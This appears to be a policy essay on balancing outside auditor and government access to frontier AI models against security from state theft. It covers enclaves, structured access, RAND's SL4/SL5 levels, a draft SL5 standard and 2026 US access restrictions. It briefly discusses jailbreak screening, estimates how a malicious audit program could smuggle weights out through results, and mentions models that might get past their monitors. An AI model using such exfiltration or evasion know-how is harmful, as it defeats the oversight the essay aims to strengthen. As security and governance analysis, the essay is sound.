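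*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an article about a physical attack on secure enclaves that is cheap and takes about three minutes, but requires access to the machine and control of the core of its operating system. Two related attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on older Intel processors. Intel (2025) says its enclaves are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, and neither Intel nor AMD plans a fix.

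In ordinary remote inference, an auditor cannot attach a device to the host's memory, but the host's technicians, intruders in the building and anyone who tampers with the machines before delivery could. The host can reduce this danger with guards, cameras and locked racks, and by having technicians work in pairs. The key service could also refuse any machine that isn't on a list of known machines in a guarded building, so that a signing key stolen from a computer elsewhere would be useless.

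The danger is much greater if the model runs in a building the user owns. NVIDIA has published a design in which an AI company sends encrypted weights to a customer's machines and releases the key only after attestation. NVIDIA says the AI company keeps exclusive control of the weights, while the customer keeps its questions private. This could suit an agency with secret data, and it is safer than handing over an ordinary copy of the weights. But the agency would have unlimited time with the hardware, and an intelligence service may be better than anyone else at taking chips apart. The AI company would still have to trust the agency and its ability to keep other people away from the machines.

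For SL4 and SL5, RAND recommends confidential computing only if it is protected against physical attacks. After TEE.fail, a host aiming for those levels cannot rely on the affected processors alone for that protection.

### Inspecting a model without taking a copy

Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor's program runs where the weights are stored and sends back only the results. To secure this, the host checks the program before it runs, and a filter releases only results of an agreed type and size. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* calls such arrangements structured access.

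The results of an audit can be much smaller than the activations they are computed from. In the earlier example, the activations for a million tokens took up 3.3 TB. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether the model represents the fact that it is being tested. The auditor's program can search each layer's activations for a pattern that tends to appear during tests. The result is one list of 16,384 numbers per layer, or 3.3 MB for all 100 layers, a million times smaller than the activations. A malicious program would need about 300,000 runs to smuggle out one terabyte of weights in results of that size.

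The auditor also has to trust the host, because a dishonest host could run the program on a safer model or change the result. Attestation could help here too by proving that the auditor's program ran unaltered. The enclave could also compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight does. The auditor could compare this with the fingerprint of the model that the company uses internally, but would need some way of knowing that the second fingerprint really came from that model.

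A joint enclave also hides the auditor's test from the developer. The developer supplies encrypted weights, the auditor supplies encrypted questions, and both approve the program that runs the model on the questions and outputs only the scores. The developer cannot train its model to pass the test, and an agency could ask questions it does not want the developer to read. Either party could attack hardware in its own building, so the most sensible place for the machine would be a guarded site run by a third party.

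Joint enclaves are still awkward to use because all the parties have to be online at the same time. The tools probably also need to handle large computations more efficiently before companies can rely on them at scale. White-box access to closed models was still untried in January 2026, so the case for this kind of inspection is based more on how it is designed than on experience. METR spent three weeks at Anthropic, but it tested the company's defences rather than the inner workings of a model.

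A supervised room at the laboratory is simpler. The company checks visitors beforehand, escorts them, bans wireless connections on their devices and lets them read documents or run experiments on its own computers. Bank and medicines regulators already use similar arrangements. The room stops visitors from taking files away, but they can still remember what they read. Supervising them also takes up staff time, and a small auditor abroad may not be able to afford weeks of travel.

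### What outsiders give up

Every remote arrangement leaves the host with power over its users, who lose some privacy. Kerner writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both faced public disputes in 2026 over what customer information their systems had accessed and kept. Some large customers, including NVIDIA and Palantir, restricted their use of advanced models for fear of exposing their own secrets, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. An auditor has a similar worry about exposing its test questions, and a rival laboratory's questions may show which problems it is working on.

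A sealed service such as Cohere's would protect these users, but the host could no longer read the log, so it couldn't compare queries with a test plan or see that a stranger was using someone else's login. A possible compromise is to run the monitoring program inside the enclave and have it report only alarms and totals. Both sides would have to approve the program, and an alarm would be harder to investigate if nobody could read the query that caused it.

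The host can also slow an auditor down by capping queries. Finding a rare dangerous answer may take 30,000 queries, which at 500 a day would last 60 days, far longer than evaluators sometimes get. Since query caps also protect against distillation, a host could have a good reason for a low cap and still welcome the delay. A contract can set the minimum number of queries and the length of the test.

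Finally, the host can replace the model with a new version or cut off access. Others can repeat an evaluator's tests only if the same version stays available. A contract can require this and give an outsider grounds to sue if the host breaks it, but a court case may last longer than the model stays at the frontier. Keeping encrypted weights in an agency's own building does not fully solve the problem, since whoever runs the key service can refuse to release the key the next time the machine restarts. An independent host could keep the model running against the developer's wishes if the developer had agreed to this beforehand and could not withdraw the key.

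| What the outsider needs | Remote arrangement | Cost or remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| To test for dangerous answers | Queries to a helpful-only version on separate machines with a low egress limit | The host sees the questions and sets the pace |
| Token probabilities and fine-tuning | An interface to a copy that stays on the host's machines | The host sees the auditor's training data |
| To study activations and gradients | The auditor's program runs beside the weights and returns small results | The host must approve the program, and there is little experience with this arrangement |
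| To keep test questions secret | A joint enclave at a guarded third-party site | The tools are slow and awkward for large models |
| To read code and training records | A supervised room at the laboratory | Visitors remember what they read, and travel is expensive |
| To use classified data | One government host shared by several agencies, perhaps with encrypted weights | The government needs a copy of the weights and has physical access to it |
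| To confirm that the tested model is the one in internal use | None yet meets this fully; attestation and fingerprints could help | The auditor still depends on the company's account of what it runs |
| To keep access when the developer objects | None on the developer's machines; an independent host might | The developer has to give up control in advance |

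## Whether security against states would narrow access again

A company that can keep criminals away from its weights may still lose them to a hostile state. SL4 and SL5, the top two levels on RAND's security scale, should stop most attacks by states, but OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. To reach the higher levels, they would need fewer connections, fewer visitors and stricter rules. Those changes could shut out the auditors and agencies that supporters of wider access want to include.

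### What SL4 and SL5 require

Each year, the most capable countries can run more than 100 of the standard operations that SL4 should stop. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation, the kind that SL5 is meant to stop, to the work of 1,000 people over several years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of public research. The document is an early draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose members include security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators.

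The table shows some of the measures that RAND adds at each level.

| | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Isolated storage for the weights, with limits on output built into the hardware | A network with no link to the outside world, except for weights in production use |
| Interfaces | Special hardware for every external interface | Strict limits on any external connection to the isolated network |
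| People | Occasional tests of employees' integrity, and vetting of investors | Supervision of everyone who has access |
| Suppliers | Audits of the source code of hardware | Software and hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source |
| Priorities | Preventing leaks comes before the company's other goals | Security comes before keeping the service running |

Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. The experts disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity and collaboration the most, which are also the most likely to keep outsiders away. If either extreme view is right, a company that excludes auditors to reach SL5 gains very little security.

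### When companies could reach SL5

In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved. Off-the-shelf products could not then protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and some of the measures needed for SL5 might take years to put in place. RAND recommended developing a device that would hold the weights and allow only the operations that machine learning needs.

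Nobody had solved that problem by July 2026. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage as the most important area for work and a tamper-proof module for weights as the eighth. Gekker and colleagues also want the government to pay for protections that no company could justify commercially. They disclose that several of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments and could gain from some of the recommendations. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level.

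The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch within six months of deciding to. Its first draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. According to MATS, a research training programme, Thiergart's team is now building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI companies.

Even that schedule may be too slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* warns that, on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for a company close to automating its research. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues for protecting internal models first. That would be easier than protecting everything at once, because an internal model has no public customers.

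### The design in the draft standard

Thiergart and colleagues propose one protected network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet. It can link several sites, including offices in a city such as San Francisco, if traffic between them passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers.

The weights stay in Weight Enclaves inside the SL5 Network. Each enclave is in a single building, and its hardware caps how much data can leave. Any program that needs direct access to the weights must run in an enclave, and the company must test and sign it first. People elsewhere on the network can query the model but not read the weights.

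Every terminal on the network has to be in a Red Zone, a room built to the standards that US intelligence agencies use for secret material. Each room has radio shielding, double doors that admit one person at a time, and normally no windows. Phones and other wireless devices stay outside.

Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, and the top two levels also require interviews with the applicant and referees. The company repeats its checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be there at all times.

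### Why strict security could narrow access

Strict security slows research. Researchers who have to wait for approval run fewer experiments, and limits on outgoing data can rule some experiments out. If teams cannot share results, they may repeat one another's mistakes. The company may also stop staff from using its newest model as an assistant, which will slow research more as models get better at it. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity than the levels below it.

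Narrower access could hurt safety research more than other work. Much of that research tests how the most capable model behaves, or whether it could get past the systems that monitor it. Researchers cannot easily substitute an older model, because the newest one may behave differently. If they need wide access to the newest model, and wide access greatly increases the risk of theft, the company has to give up some safety research or some security.

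Access can be wide because many people and AI systems have it, or because it allows many kinds of experiment. Ten thousand employees who can only type questions have the first kind of wide access, and ten auditors who can run any experiment have the second. Strict security limits the kinds of experiment much more directly than it limits the number of people and AI systems with access.

The loss of productivity also depends on how early a company prepares. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a forum post addressed to a laboratory's head of security, argues that the loss would be much greater if the company waited until security became critical and then forced engineers onto a hastily built system. It suggests starting with a small trial, such as an isolated office for employees who volunteer. Including auditors in the trial would reveal problems with outside access while they were still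 easy to fix.

### Whether a few custodians could serve many users

Most users never need access to the weights. The RAND experts who wanted to cut the number of people with access to the low tens were not counting those who only send queries. A company could limit access to the weights to 20 people and still let thousands send queries, much as Los Alamos does on a smaller scale with scientists from three laboratories.

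This reply works fairly well for SL4. Output limits need not disrupt the work of a small group of outside testers, since ten auditors receive only about 20 megabytes of text a day in the earlier example. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits extremely useful, with almost no drawbacks, while others thought they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use. The second view is more convincing for a public service with a terabyte of traffic a day than for a model with ten outside users.

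The reply is weaker for SL5. RAND's 2024 report dealt only with the weights and allowed production use outside the isolated network. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues also protects the company's research and the model's answers, since a thief could use the answers for distillation. It forbids public-facing systems on the network. An auditor could still query the model without touching the weights, but only from a Red Zone.

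This would make escorts a bottleneck. Suppose one employee at the highest level can watch five visitors. Ten auditors visiting for 20 working days would need two escorts, or 40 days of staff time, which a large company could spare. But 500 government analysts working at once would need 100 escorts, more than the total number of custodians some of RAND's experts would allow.

The company could instead vet the analysts to the highest level. But the draft uses that level for the custodians of the weights, so the company would give hundreds of people a status designed for a few. A better rule would separate permission to be in the room from permission to handle the weights. Analysts could then work without an escort at terminals that only let them question the model.

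Escorts would be less of a problem for auditors who test safeguards or study a model's internals, because these auditors work in small teams. But they need to run a greater variety of experiments.

| What the auditor wants to do | What the draft allows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ask ordinary questions | Queries from a Red Zone | Vetting or an escort, and probably travel |
| Try to get past the model's safeguards | Only questions that pass screening or that a human reviewer clears | Screening treats these questions as attacks |
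| Read the model's reasoning | No ban, but a suggestion to remove the reasoning to save bandwidth | The company may send only the final answer |
| Study activations or fine-tune the model | Tested and signed programs inside a Weight Enclave | A wait before each new program can run |
| Run the model elsewhere | A copy on encrypted drives for another Weight Enclave | The recipient would have to build an SL5 site |

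Screening could seriously interfere with an audit. Under the draft, companies should isolate all data from outside and check it for poisoned training examples and for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. This is reasonable because a hostile state could try to sabotage a model through material an auditor brings in. But an auditor who tests safeguards brings a large collection of jailbreaks. If the company's staff have to clear each one, they can read the test in advance, and the company could train the model to pass it. An independent reviewer would be a better choice to do the screening.

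Access to a model's reasoning is easier to arrange. If the model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer, the ten auditors' daily total rises from 5 million tokens to 55 million, or about 0.2 GB, which is still below the earlier example's limit of 0.4 GB a day. The company could remove the reasoning from its own heavy traffic and keep it for the auditors.

Work on a model's internals would become much slower. Researchers usually write a few lines of code, look at the result, and then decide what to write next. The draft bans this way of working inside Weight Enclaves. If each new program took two days to approve, an auditor on a 20-day visit could make only ten attempts, perhaps as many as in one afternoon of ordinary work. The company could reduce the delay by approving common analyses beforehand, so that the auditor only had to change the settings. This wouldn't cover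 tests that nobody had thought of before the visit.

Whether SL5 narrows access therefore depends on what the outsider wants to do. An agency that only asks the model questions could keep most of its current access if the company paid for enough rooms and escorts. SL5 would considerably restrict an auditor who wants to explore a model's internals freely. But such access was still untried in January 2026, so SL5 would mostly block an improvement that auditors hope for.

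SL5 could also widen the gap between insiders and the public. A company cannot sell a model from a network with no public-facing systems, so it would have to keep a less protected copy elsewhere or not release the model. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies' earnings from using their models for research to grow relative to their earnings from selling access. A company in that position might find it easy not to release a model.

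### Closed areas inside AI companies

Companies have already begun to shut out some of their own staff. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and has separate areas for private and public meetings, according to Constantin's summary of the November 2026 Financial Times investigation. Meta's Superintelligence Lab is in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

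Former intelligence officials now have senior roles at these companies too. Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, is on OpenAI's board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA, and the former senator Roy Blunt. Their experience is useful against foreign spies, and RAND wants an SL4 security team to have dealt with intelligence agencies before.

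Turnstiles and locked buildings mainly protect conversations, screens and papers. They cost far less than an SL5 data centre, so companies can introduce them years earlier. A company could therefore become much more secretive well before its weights are safe from states. A senior vice-president who has to ask before visiting the laboratory is also less likely to notice problems there.

### The US government's moves in 2026

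In June 2026 the US government showed that it could decide who uses a frontier model. The dates below come mainly from RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary published that month.

- **Before June.** Anthropic and the Defense Department fell out over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.
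- **2 June.** The White House published an executive order that provides for a voluntary government preview of the most capable models before any other partner sees them. A classified threshold determines which models it covers.
- **9 June.** Anthropic launched Fable 5.
- **12 June.** Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, wherever they lived. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees.
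- **30 June.** The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions.

Anthropic switched off both models for every customer because it would otherwise have had to separate foreign nationals from Americans immediately. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the company planned to begin restoring access on 1 July. Officials had cited national security and disagreed with Anthropic about a possible way around the model's safeguards. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the limits after reviewing those concerns.

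The order covered use of the models, so it would also have applied to people who had never had access to the weights. A company with 20 custodians and thousands of users can lose all of its foreign users overnight. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality.

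The order could soon have blocked outside testing. The UK's AI Security Institute ran tests with Mythos 5 in late July. If the order had still been in force, the institute's British staff could not have used the model, and Anthropic would not have learned how it behaved in those tests. An order like this could also deprive a company of much of its own workforce. Thiergart said in her 2025 talk that an extremely high proportion of AI companies' technical staff are not US citizens, and that some may be in critical jobs that nobody else could fill.

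RUSI accepts that governments may have good reasons to examine frontier models, but it objects to access rules that a few people set in secret, with no published criteria and no appeal for those they exclude. By contrast, the AI Act sets out the EU's powers to evaluate models and lets it appoint independent experts to do the work. A company can read the Act and challenge how the EU uses those powers, which it cannot do with a classified threshold.

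RUSI also worries that companies will have to negotiate with the government one at a time. A preview may be officially voluntary, but a company that the government has just called a supply chain risk is in a weak position to refuse. Companies that hope for government contracts have another reason to agree. RUSI argues that a shared standard for access would help all of them resist pressure.

### How secrecy affects insiders' power

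Strict security makes the group of insiders that Forethought worries about smaller and gives that group a good excuse to keep others out. Under the Task Force's draft, a company vets its own staff and its security chief accredits the secure rooms. An executive who wanted to avoid scrutiny could therefore reject an auditor at the background check or declare the auditor's room unsafe. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the government may have to help with vetting because private checks are weaker. Government help would improve the checks but would also let officials decide who can scrutinize the company.

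Smaller groups are also better at keeping wrongdoing secret. Across the range of leak rates that Grimes estimated, a group of 5,000 people has a 9% to 97% chance of exposure within five years, while a group of 50 has a 0.1% to 6% chance. Those rates are very rough, but they do come from cases of exposed wrongdoing. Monitoring could make exposure even less likely, since a system that catches a spy copying documents can also catch an employee collecting evidence for a regulator.

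Two-person control is the simplest safeguard, and the draft already requires it for critical operations on the weights. It can stop one disloyal employee but does much less against a chief executive who can dismiss both of the people involved, unless one of them works for somebody else. The company could give an outside body part of a cryptographic key needed to copy the weights, switch off the logs or train a version without safeguards. The outside body could then obstruct urgent work, so the agreement would need to set a deadline for its decisions.

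Auditors with clearances could inspect the model and the records of how the company uses it. But some of the draft's conditions suit employees better than auditors. Staff face limits on second jobs from the middle level upwards, and at the highest level also on where they can work after they leave. The company would have to adapt these rules for auditors, who normally work for several laboratories. The draft also leaves open how to vet non-US citizens, which matters for any foreign institute that wants to take part. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make it harder to exclude an auditor for asking awkward questions.

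Legislators and judges could act as a check on both the executive branch and the company. The US Congress already has secure rooms for reading secret documents, and the draft's Red Zones follow related standards. A terminal in one of those rooms would let legislators' technical staff question a model without receiving the weights. They would also need the company's logs and test results, because a model's answers would not show what its owners had used it for. A court could hear access disputes in closed session.

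Secret oversight has its own weaknesses. A special US court supervised the NSA's surveillance under PRISM, yet most Americans learned of the programme only when Edward Snowden leaked it. Judges and legislators who depend on an agency for their information may not know what to ask. Oversight would be stronger if they could send their own auditors into the laboratory and employees could report to them without breaking the company's secrecy rules.

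### Whether theft by a hostile state would be worse

The best argument for accepting narrower access is that theft by a hostile state could do more harm than abuse by insiders. A company and its government are at least subject to domestic courts, elections and the press, while a foreign state that steals the weights is not. Its leaders might use the model to tighten their control at home, with no auditors to stop them. The theft also could not be undone, whereas a court or a new government might still reverse a bad decision about access.

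Sabotage adds to the danger. Once AI systems do most AI research, a laboratory could lose its lead after a short interruption, and Thiergart fears that it might never recover. A foreign intelligence service could also corrupt a model so that it performed slightly worse for months before anyone noticed. Measures such as screening and isolated networks protect against sabotage as well as theft.

There are two reasons for doubt. Courts and elections restrain insiders only as long as insiders cannot get around them, and a sufficiently powerful model might help them do so. A stolen copy might also leave two rival states with similar capabilities, each able to restrain the other. But that would be a poor substitute for oversight, because it would not protect either country's citizens from their own leaders and would give both states a reason to cut corners on safety.

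The comparison also assumes that narrower access would keep the hostile state out, which is unlikely at today's level of security. Restrictions on outsiders make more sense once a company has fixed its larger weaknesses.

By that time the buildings will already exist. Thiergart and colleagues warn that companies cannot add secure facilities and specialised chips at short notice, which is why their draft starts with them. Companies also cannot quickly add terminals for auditors, pre-approved programs for studying a model's internals, or keys shared with an outside body. If companies leave these out of their plans for 2028, they will be able to say truthfully that they have no secure way to give outsiders access.
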